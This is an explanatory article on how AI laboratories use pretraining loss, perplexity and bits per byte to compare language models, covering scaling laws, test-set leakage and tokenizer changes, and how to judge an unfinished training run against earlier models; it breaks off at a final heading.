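# How AI laboratories use training loss curves to compare models and estimate capability gains

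## What a training loss curve measures

A training loss curve is a graph of how badly a language model predicts text at each point in its training. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to raise the probability of the text that actually comes next. Loss measures the error in these predictions and falls as they improve. Developers can calculate it at any point in a training run, so they can compare a new model with its predecessors long before training ends.

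Laboratories rarely share their training losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published those of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own loss history on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026).

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their collection of web pages held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

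At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average penalty over all the tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

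In this example, each word in "She put the kettle on the stove." is one token, as is the full stop. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | put | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| She put | the | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| She put the | kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| She put the kettle | on | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| She put the kettle on | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| She put the kettle on the | stove | 0.40 | 0.92 |
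| She put the kettle on the stove | . | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The penalties add up to about 12.9, and dividing by the seven predictions gives a loss of 1.84. Two words, "put" and "kettle", account for more than two thirds of the total. Doubling the probability of "kettle" to 0.02 would lower the loss to 1.74, even though a word sampled from the model at that point would still be wrong 98 times in 100. Small differences in loss can therefore come from improvements that don't change the model's top guess.

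Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the kettle sentence it is about 6.3, which means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 6.3 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. People often say "perplexity" but quote the logarithm, which causes some confusion.

OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that the company credits with groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14, and the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The perplexities are low partly because the test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, and program code is full of fixed forms.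 Comparing them with the 6.3 for the kettle sentence, or with another laboratory's figures, requires a common text and a common unit such as bits per byte.

### The curve of a single run

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program calculates the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. In their standard setup, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and trained each model for 250,000 steps.

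The loss on these batches is the training loss. It requires no extra computation because the program already calculates it, but it can mislead when text is repeated. A run of that length processes about 131 billion tokens, so it would go through a collection of 22.9 billion tokens nearly six times, and a model trained repeatedly on the same text can begin to memorise it. The training loss then keeps falling while predictions of new text stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overfitting. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues kept 660 million tokens out of training and measured the loss on those. These tokens are a held-out set, and the loss on them is the held-out loss or test loss.

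When there is enough text that the model sees each passage only once, the training loss nearly equals the test loss, which is measured on held-out text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the training loss, smoothed to remove the jumps between batches, as an unbiased estimate of the test loss for models trained this way. A laboratory comparing models over several years still needs the held-out set, because the training text changes from one model to the next and a model can get a lower training loss simply by having easier text.

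A typical curve starts high: an untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, the natural logarithm of that number. The loss drops steeply as the model learns which tokens are common and which tend to follow one another, then falls more and more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after the early phase, they could describe the remaining effect of training time as (2,100/S)^0.76, where S is the number of steps, adjusted for batch size. That amount is 1.0 after 2,100 steps, 0.17 after 21,000 and 0.03 after 210,000. On ordinary axes, the later part of the curve looks almost flat, though most of the money is spent there. Researchers usually plot loss on logarithmic axes, where this kind of decline is close to a straight line.

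The loss often falls quickly near the end of a run because developers then make the training steps smaller, a practice called learning-rate decay. A model halfway through its run is therefore somewhat better than its current loss suggests.

At intervals during training, the laboratory saves a copy of the model's weights, called a snapshot or checkpoint. It measures the snapshot's loss on the held-out set to get one point on the held-out curve, and it can run other tests on the snapshot while the main run continues. The curve described here follows one model through its training. People also use the term "loss curve" for the charts that OpenAI and Anthropic released, which show how the loss changed from model to model over the years.

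### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, has been trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or more exam questions, since both are plausible continuations.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Its main component in current systems is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Microsoft AI (2026) gives a recent example in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. The company refined the architecture and data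 in pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning for many thousands of steps and plotted the model's performance on science, mathematics and coding tasks over those steps. Unlike a loss curve, the resulting reward curve rises as the model improves, and it measures success at chosen tasks rather than prediction of text in general.

Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Whether this is a serious gap depends on what the later stage does. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, holds that pretraining creates the abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. If so, the base model's loss tracks the more fundamental quantity. He grants that newer methods can blur the line between the stages, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases capability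 without reducing perplexity. This suggests that two systems with the same base loss can differ greatly in what they do.

### The scaling law and the loss floor

Loss is useful for planning partly because it changes in a regular way from one model to the next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that test loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, lowered the loss by about 5%. Their exponent for compute, 0.050, implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

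A pure power law eventually heads towards zero, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real trend would have to flatten before then. Hoffmann and colleagues built the flattening into their formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs.

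- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, one with unlimited size and unlimited training. It corresponds to the entropy of the text, meaning the unpredictability that is really there.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a model of finite size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. It shrinks as D grows.

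*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 paper, fitted the formula to C4, a public collection of web text, and its constants work out at E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents about 0.353. These constants can only illustrate the two models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, Gopher and Chinchilla, because both were trained on other text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, which they trained with the same compute budget, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.87 + 0.05 + 0.13, or 2.05, for Gopher and 1.87 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 2.02 before the terms are rounded, for Chinchilla. The difference is only about 0.03, but Hoffmann and colleagues found Chinchilla clearly better on a wide range of tasks, with a gain of more than 7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

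Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to settle a disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, so the losses partway along its curves were higher than runs planned to stop at those points would have reached. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it was and contributed to the earlier team's advice to increase model size faster than training text.

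The formula remains an empirical fit. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that nobody has established why cross-entropy should follow a power law. A good fit also does not guarantee a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed the original data of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that the formula described the whole set well, but that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted. This is a problem for a laboratory planning its biggest model, because it has to predict across a large gap.

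The constant E is the loss floor, or irreducible loss. In the kettle sentence, even the best-informed reader couldn't know after "She put the" that the next word would be "kettle" and not "coat" or "book", so any predictor would incur some penalty on that word. The floor depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so there is no single floor for all language. The C4 fit estimates a floor of 1.87 per token, while OpenAI's recent models have losses below 0.8 on the company's code.

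OpenAI does not know the floor for its own test set, which affects how its loss figures should be interpreted. If the floor is zero, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is a 16% reduction. If the floor were 0.60 (an illustrative value), the loss that a model could still remove would have fallen by nearly half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Pachocki expects that, close to the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but without an estimate of the floor, it is hard to tell how close current models are to it.

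### Why laboratories compare losses

The most obvious reason to evaluate small runs and early snapshots is cost, because they can reveal a mistake before the developer pays for the full run. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company first matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available model, in a run costing about $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up tenfold, at about $4 million, and judged the resulting base model by perplexity. These results are the company's own claims.

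Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, are poorly suited to measuring unfinished models. A base model that has never learned to follow instructions can fail a test even when it has learned most of the subject matter, and a small model, or one early in training, may score no better than chance on hard questions while its loss falls steadily. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers have generally considered task scores hard to predict reliably and have used pretraining loss as a proxy, although the paper's own results, from work at Apple, challenge that view.

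Benchmarks also saturate: once models solve nearly all the tasks, the score can no longer separate a good model from a better one. OpenAI considers the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period to have been largely saturated by about the time of GPT-4. A more recent example comes from METR, a research group that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little to establish its upper limit.

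One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index still needs a supply of tasks hard enough for the newest models. A laboratory can keep using the same held-out set until the loss approaches its lowest achievable value, and can evaluate a snapshot from the first week of training as easily as a finished base model.

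## Choosing the test text and the unit of loss

A model's loss depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares base models in bits per byte, a form of loss explained below. The company's own model, MAI-Base-1, scored 0.244 on program code and 0.442 on questions and answers, because code is much easier to predict. Anyone comparing models over several years therefore needs to use the same text throughout and a unit that means the same thing for every model.

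### General text, code and private code

The simplest test set is a held-out part of the training collection. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained small models on Dolma-3, a large open collection of text, and measured their loss on 5 million held-out documents from the same collection. This works well within one study, where every model learns from the same source, but less well for a company whose training text changes from model to model. Much general text also has little relevance to the tasks the company wants its models to perform, and copies of public text may turn up in later training data.

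Microsoft AI uses nearly 40 test texts and combines the results with fixed weights: 50% for code, 17.5% for mathematics, 17.5% for other science and engineering, 10% for general knowledge and 5% for multilingual text. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so the company first expresses each loss relative to a fixed reference model's loss on the same text. The weights reflect the company's interest in coding and reasoning, and a company with other priorities could reasonably rank the same models differently.

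Private code is attractive as a test text because web crawlers can't collect what a company has never published. Microsoft AI tests models on the source code of its own training software. Magic uses its own codebase and private codebases that it acquired from other startups. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says he reports losses on code because OpenAI now relies on them most to judge its progress in pretraining.

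Pachocki also explains that code is the wrong text for judging GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what they were trained on, their ability to predict it is a poor proxy for their general capabilities. A model that has seen little code will predict it badly even if it writes good English, so a chart of code losses would exaggerate the gap between the early models and their successors. He thinks comparing the old and new models on general text would still be informative.

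A milder version of this problem affects recent models too. Code was about a quarter of the unique text Microsoft AI collected for MAI-Base-1, but the company repeated the code enough to make it 54.6% of the training tokens. If a developer raises the share of code from one model to the next, the loss on code will probably fall faster than the loss on other text. OpenAI's series could therefore show faster progress than the same models would make on history books or medical papers.

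Magic's measurements of four openly available base models illustrate how much the choice of text matters. The values are in bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Model | Private code | Recent research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |

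The four models are within 2% of one another on code. On worked mathematics, Nvidia's Nemotron is 9% better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference that a comparison on code alone would not have shown. However, another model, Kimi K3, wrote the mathematics solutions, so a low loss on this text partly reflects how well a model predicts Kimi K3's way of writing solutions.

Microsoft AI compared six base models on code, questions and answers, science, and mathematics, and the models ranked in the same order on all four. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first even on Microsoft's own code, so familiarity with the company's habits can't have affected the ranking much. Large differences between models seem to persist when the test text changes, though small ones may not.

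Models generally have lower loss on text that resembles their training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found a similar pattern in benchmark scores, which closely followed the word overlap between the pretraining text and the benchmark. The researchers measured this overlap partly with a word-level cross-entropy that ignores word order and does not depend on any model's tokenizer. Their results concern task scores, but they are a reason to check what a model was trained on before taking a low loss as a sign of general ability.

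### Deriving bits per byte

Because loss is an average per token, it depends on both the quality of the predictions and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the kettle sentence, the penalties added up to 12.9 over seven predictions, for a loss of 1.84. Suppose another tokenizer treats "on the" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.30, the product of the earlier 0.60 and 0.50. The penalty for that token is 1.20, the same as the two old penalties combined. The total is still 12.9, but it is now divided by six predictions, so the loss rises to 2.15 even though the model predicts the sentence just as well.

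To fix this, developers divide the total by the number of bytes (the units in which computers store text), which the tokenizer can't change. In the usual encoding, an unaccented letter, a digit or a space takes one byte, and most Chinese characters take three.

The calculation has three steps. Multiplying the loss per token by the number of tokens gives the total penalty in nats, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes gives the result:

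bits per byte = (loss per token in nats / 0.693) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

Here is the calculation for two invented models on the same text of 1,000,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250,000 | 220,000 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Total penalty, in nats | 225,000 | 217,800 |
| Total penalty, in bits | 324,600 | 314,200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.314 |

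Model B predicts the text better than model A, with a total loss 3% lower, even though its loss per token is 10% higher. Its tokens average about 4.5 bytes, compared with 4.0 for model A, so each prediction covers more text and is harder to get right.

Bits per byte also measures how small a file the text could be compressed into using a model's predictions. The uncompressed text takes up 8 bits per byte, or 8 million bits. A compression program that used model B's probabilities could store it in about 314,000 bits, roughly 4% of the original size. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

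When two models share a tokenizer and a test text, the ratio of tokens to bytes is the same for both, so the loss per token is enough to compare them. Microsoft AI compares its own models this way and uses bits per byte for models from other companies.

### Faults in the test set

The best-known fault is leakage, where some of the test text gets into the training data. The model can memorise that text, which lowers its loss there but not on fresh text of the same kind. Leakage can also raise scores on tests that new training data wasn't meant to affect. When Microsoft AI added data meant to improve coding, scores sometimes rose on tests of obscure general knowledge. The company attributes such results to leakage, since people often post copies of benchmarks on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code.

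Microsoft AI also checks the penalties for signs of memorisation. It calculates how much of the improvement in loss between two checkpoints comes from tokens with a penalty below 0.01, meaning that the model gave them a probability above 99%. A high share suggests memorised text, but text with a very repetitive structure can also produce one, so the check is harder to interpret for code than for prose.

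Developers try to prevent leaks by searching for overlaps between test and training data. Magic removed any test document that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data, along with documents that were too similar overall. It also removed copies of open-source software from its code tests, because a private codebase usually contains some public code. But Microsoft AI calls its own filters imperfect, and Magic found that Nemotron could predict specific numbers and phrases from medical documents even after another model had reworded the documents. A company can also search only its own training data, though Magic points out that any leaks into its competitors' models would improve those models' results, not Magic's.

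As a test set ages, it can also become easier for newer models, even if none of it was copied into their training data. Newer models learn from text written after the test set was fixed, in which programs use the same libraries, articles discuss the same events, and a company's code often grows out of its earlier code. A test set more recent than the oldest model in the comparison is harder for that model, which has to predict names and tools that did not exist when it was trained.

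The sign of ageing is that newer models improve more on the old test set than on text written after every model's training data ends. Finding such text takes care because one model can have several cut-off dates. For MAI-Base-1, they range from June 2025 for public code to March 2026 for books and journals. Magic writes new tests of detailed knowledge for each generation of models and uses them only once. This also keeps it from gradually fitting its methods to the test.

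Loss measured on a small test set has sampling error, meaning that another sample of the same kind of text would have given a somewhat different loss. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is s/√n, where n is the number of documents and s is the standard deviation of the loss across documents. For code, counting files is safer than counting tokens, because tokens in the same file tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict.

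Suppose a test set has 400 files of similar length, and the loss varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average loss is then 0.20/√400, or 0.01. The difference between two models is usually more certain than this, because a file that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If the difference varies from file to file with a standard deviation of only 0.04, its standard error is 0.002. A developer can check whether the models' ranking depends on the choice of files by repeatedly drawing random selections of them and comparing the models on each. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but doesn't help if the test set consists of the wrong kind of text.

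The last fault is a change of tokenizer between generations, which causes a step in a chart of loss per token at the first model with the new tokenizer. Converting the losses to bits per byte removes the step.

### Doubts about OpenAI's series

OpenAI's chart is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip at GPT-4.5, and then falls steeply through 2026. Pachocki attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Others have asked whether the measurement could explain some of the chart's shape.

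Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary generally divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good.

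If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, its chart probably makes progress since GPT-4 look smaller than it was. Suppose that o200k splits the company's code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure). GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then equal 0.96 with the new tokenizer, and the fall to 0.76 would be 0.20 instead of 0.15. Some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would become a decline. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, because the switch to o200k happened two years earlier.

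Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written extensively on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The small test set is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In the example above, even 25 files would give a standard error of 0.008 for the difference between two models, far below the 0.15 drop in loss from GPT-4 to OpenAI's best reported model. Sampling error could more easily change the order of models with close losses, or make a short stretch of the curve look flat.

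The age of the test set and the mix of training data are more plausible explanations, because either could produce a steep fall in loss for the most recent models. OpenAI has published some of its software, so later training data could include released versions of files in the snapshot, or code derived from them. A larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss without any leak. That would be a real improvement at predicting code, but not evidence of an equal improvement in everything else. Neither explanation has direct evidence. OpenAI could test both by measuring the same models, in bits per byte, on newly written code and on a fixed sample of general text.

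### Microsoft's result on OpenAI's test set

Microsoft has supplied the only direct comparison between companies. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. In the statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Suleyman describes this as roughly similar to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used the same text and tokenizer, so their losses per token are directly comparable.

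The model appears to be MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days in August and September. Post-training was still under way when Microsoft announced the model.

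On this test set, Microsoft's model needs about 8% more bits than the OpenAI model at 0.76 to encode the same code. This partly eases Ord's concern. If the low losses of recent OpenAI models came only from test code leaking into OpenAI's training data, a model that Microsoft trained separately should not have come so close to them. But Microsoft is not fully independent, since it has access to the test set and, Exame reports, holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. Its result also can't show whether the flat part of OpenAI's curve is genuine, or how a model reached 0.76.

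Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. He expects that comparisons among more laboratories will need other evaluation datasets and may have to use bits per byte, because the laboratories' tokenizers differ.

### Requirements for a shared test set

Pachocki believes that laboratories can find ways to compare their base models once they commit to transparency. Measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for differences between tokenizers, but finding a test text that is fair to every laboratory is harder. One company's codebase would be a poor choice because that company's models may have learned from related code and its staff can inspect the test at any time. A better test would combine newly written or unpublished text from several sources and report a separate result for each kind of text. A single combined score would require the laboratories to agree on weights,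 and Microsoft AI's 50% weight for code would suit some of them better than others.

The organisers would have to replace the text regularly as it aged. To keep the series continuous, they could measure several models on both the old and the new text. Laboratories would then need to keep the weights of their older models. Each new text would need enough documents to distinguish models with similar losses, and a published margin of error.

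Everyone would also have to run the test the same way. A model that can see more of the preceding text usually predicts the next token better, and the amount varies widely. Microsoft AI, for example, trained MAI-Base-1 first on sequences of 16,384 tokens and finally on sequences of 262,144. The rules would need to fix this amount and specify how to divide long documents. Smaller details also matter. Models can learn the quirks of text-extraction software, so Magic built its tests with different software from the one it used for its training data. It also ran the open models through two inference programs, which are used to operate finished models, and found problems in some configurations.

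Access may be the hardest requirement to meet. Microsoft AI notes that most commercial interfaces do not let an outsider calculate a model's loss, so it had to limit its comparison to models with open weights. For closed models, either the laboratories receive the text and run the test themselves, which risks a leak, or an outside evaluator runs it on the laboratories' systems. The evaluator could keep the text secret until the measurement, but would need access to base models that most companies never release.

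## Comparing an unfinished run with earlier models

A large pretraining run lasts weeks or months, during which the team has to decide whether to continue, change or stop it. The team can measure each new snapshot's loss on the held-out set and compare it with the losses of earlier models. But the earlier models are finished, while the new one is partway through a run that is usually longer. The comparison therefore depends on which point of the old run the team matches with the snapshot, and on how much further the new loss will fall.

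### Equal tokens, equal compute and equal fraction of the run

Two hypothetical models share a tokenizer and a test set. The older one has 100 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens. The newer one has 200 billion parameters and has trained on 4 trillion of a planned 10 trillion tokens.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a common estimate of training compute, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the older run took 2.4 × 10^24 operations and the new one will take five times as many. The team can line up the two curves in three ways.

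| Alignment | Point in the older run | Point in the new run | What the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 4 trillion (finished) | 4 trillion (40%) | Which model learns more from the same amount of text? |
| Equal compute | 4 trillion (finished) | 2 trillion (20%) | Which run gets more from the same amount of computation? |
| Equal fraction | 1.6 trillion (40%) | 4 trillion (40%) | Is the new run following a similar course? |

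Comparing the models at equal tokens favours the larger one, which spends twice as much computation on every token. Comparing them at equal compute tends to put a large model at a disadvantage early in its run. At 2 trillion tokens the new model has seen only 10 tokens per parameter, against 40 for the finished older one, so a higher loss at that point would not be a reason for concern. Comparing them at an equal fraction of their runs puts both at the same stage of their learning-rate schedules, provided the schedules have the same shape. It doesn't measure efficiency, because the new run has used five times as much compute at every fraction.

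The three alignments coincide when two runs have the same size and length. This is rarely true of different generations of large models, but it is how researchers usually test a single change to a training method. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a model benefits from a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before it sees ordinary text. Their standard runs all used 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their starting weights. However, the warm-up gave one model in each pair 500 extra training steps. To check whether the extra steps alone explained the gains, they trained control models that spent those 500 steps on ordinary text. These scored on average within 0.4 points of the models without any warm-up.

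### The effect of learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The direction of each step is partly noise, because it is calculated from a batch, a small sample of the training text. While the learning rate is high, this noise keeps shifting the weights, and the loss stays higher than it would if the learning rate were lowered and the weights could settle.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Cerebras, describes this in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the lingering effect of the model's starting weights, which dominates early in training. Variance is the effect of noisy updates, which limits how low the loss can go later. Learning-rate decay suppresses the variance and produces a steep final drop in loss. The researchers found no such drop with a constant learning rate.

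If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, it is still about 60% of its peak when the run is 40% complete. A checkpoint from that point still lacks most of the benefit of learning rate decay, while the finished earlier model has all of it.

The most direct remedy is a decay branch. The team copies the snapshot, trains the copy on a little more text while reducing its learning rate to near zero, and measures the loss. The main run continues from the original snapshot at the higher learning rate. Each branch takes extra compute, but the team can also test the resulting model on tasks.

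Branches work best when the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Bergsma and colleagues point out that with a constant learning rate, every step is also the endpoint of a shorter run. A branch from any point in the constant phase therefore gives roughly what the team would have got by planning a shorter run from the start. A learning rate that falls throughout the run lacks this property, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues objected to the mid-run losses of Kaplan's team. If both models had a constant phase, the team can also compare snapshots from those phases without any branch.

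A cheaper option is to calculate the effect of decay. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) proposed a formula that predicts the loss at any step from the learning rates used up to that step. In simplified notation, it is

L = L0 + A/F^a − C × R

F is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, a rough measure of how much training has taken place. R grows when the learning rate falls, and each reduction takes effect gradually over the following steps. The researchers fit the constants L0, A, C and a to measured curves. With those constants, a team can estimate the loss it would reach by starting the decay now, without running a branch.

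In later work, Qiu and colleagues built a simple model of the noise in training updates that accurately predicted loss curves under several schedules. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the shape of the curve on small runs, then used it to stop unpromising runs early when tuning larger models. Without such a formula, these decisions can be informal. The developers of Falcon, an openly available model, chose their final learning rate by continuing whichever run was performing best after the initial warm-up. This is risky because a run with a higher learning rate has more noise for the later decay to remove, so it may overtake the run that was ahead early on.

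### A worked comparison at 40% of the tokens

Suppose both invented models had a phase with a constant learning rate, and the older one's learning rate then fell over its last 0.4 trillion tokens. The team starts a decay branch of the same length from the new model's 40% snapshot. These are the losses, also invented.

| Measurement | Tokens seen | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, just before decay | 3.6 trillion | 0.945 |
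| Older model, finished | 4.0 trillion | 0.900 |
| New model, before decay | 3.6 trillion | 0.930 |
| New model, 40% snapshot | 4.0 trillion | 0.925 |
| New model, end of decay branch | 4.4 trillion | 0.880 |

On raw loss, the snapshot trails the finished predecessor by 0.025. After the branch, the new model leads by 0.020.

Some of that lead comes from the branch's extra 0.4 trillion tokens. The main run's loss at the same token count shows how much. If that loss is 0.921 at 4.4 trillion tokens, with the learning rate still constant, the extra text accounts for 0.004 of the branch's improvement and the decay for 0.041. A branch started at 3.6 trillion tokens would have finished with the same token count as the older model, and its lead would probably have been closer to 0.015, which is also the gap between the two models before decay.

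The new model has therefore learned more from the same amount of text, and it has 6 trillion tokens of training left, so the team has good reason to continue. But the team can't yet claim that its method is more efficient, because the model at the end of the branch has used 2.2 times as much compute as its predecessor.

### Forecasting the final loss from smaller runs

A team can also compare a run with a forecast of its own final loss. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their final losses on text from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the formula

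L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss floor. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run, and reported that the forecast predicted the final loss with high accuracy. The report's chart shows GPT-4 very close to the fitted curve. The report omits the constants, the amount of compute and any numerical error, so outsiders can't tell exactly how accurate the forecast was. It also describes a forecast of coding scores, which are harder to predict.

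The floor in such a fit is hard to estimate, and the forecast depends on it. Suppose a company measures a loss of 1.794 with one millionth of the compute of its planned large run, and 1.354 with one ten-thousandth. A floor of 0.60 and an exponent of −0.10 fit both results exactly and give a forecast final loss of 0.90. A floor of 0.50 and an exponent of about −0.09 fit them just as well but give a forecast of 0.87. The difference between these forecasts is larger than the gap between the old and new models in the worked example. A third run, with one hundred-millionth of the compute, would help decide between the two fits, since they predict losses of 2.49 and 2.46 at that size. Developers therefore need small runs over a wide range of compute, with little noise in their losses.

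A new model can beat its predecessor comfortably and still fall short of the forecast from its own small-scale versions, which suggests that something went wrong when the team scaled up. Without the forecast, the team might not notice the problem.

Developers have since published little about how well their forecasts work for their largest models. OpenAI's loss history, published in the November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a single loss for each model. It includes no curves from within a run and no earlier forecasts to compare with the results.

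Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the company let METR's researchers see benchmark scores for unreleased models and "estimates of how models are progressing" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He did not specify in the statement whether the estimates included loss forecasts. Anthropic redacted much of METR's public report. McCandlish argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. Cerebras has been more open, but its published models are far smaller.

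### One curve for runs of different sizes

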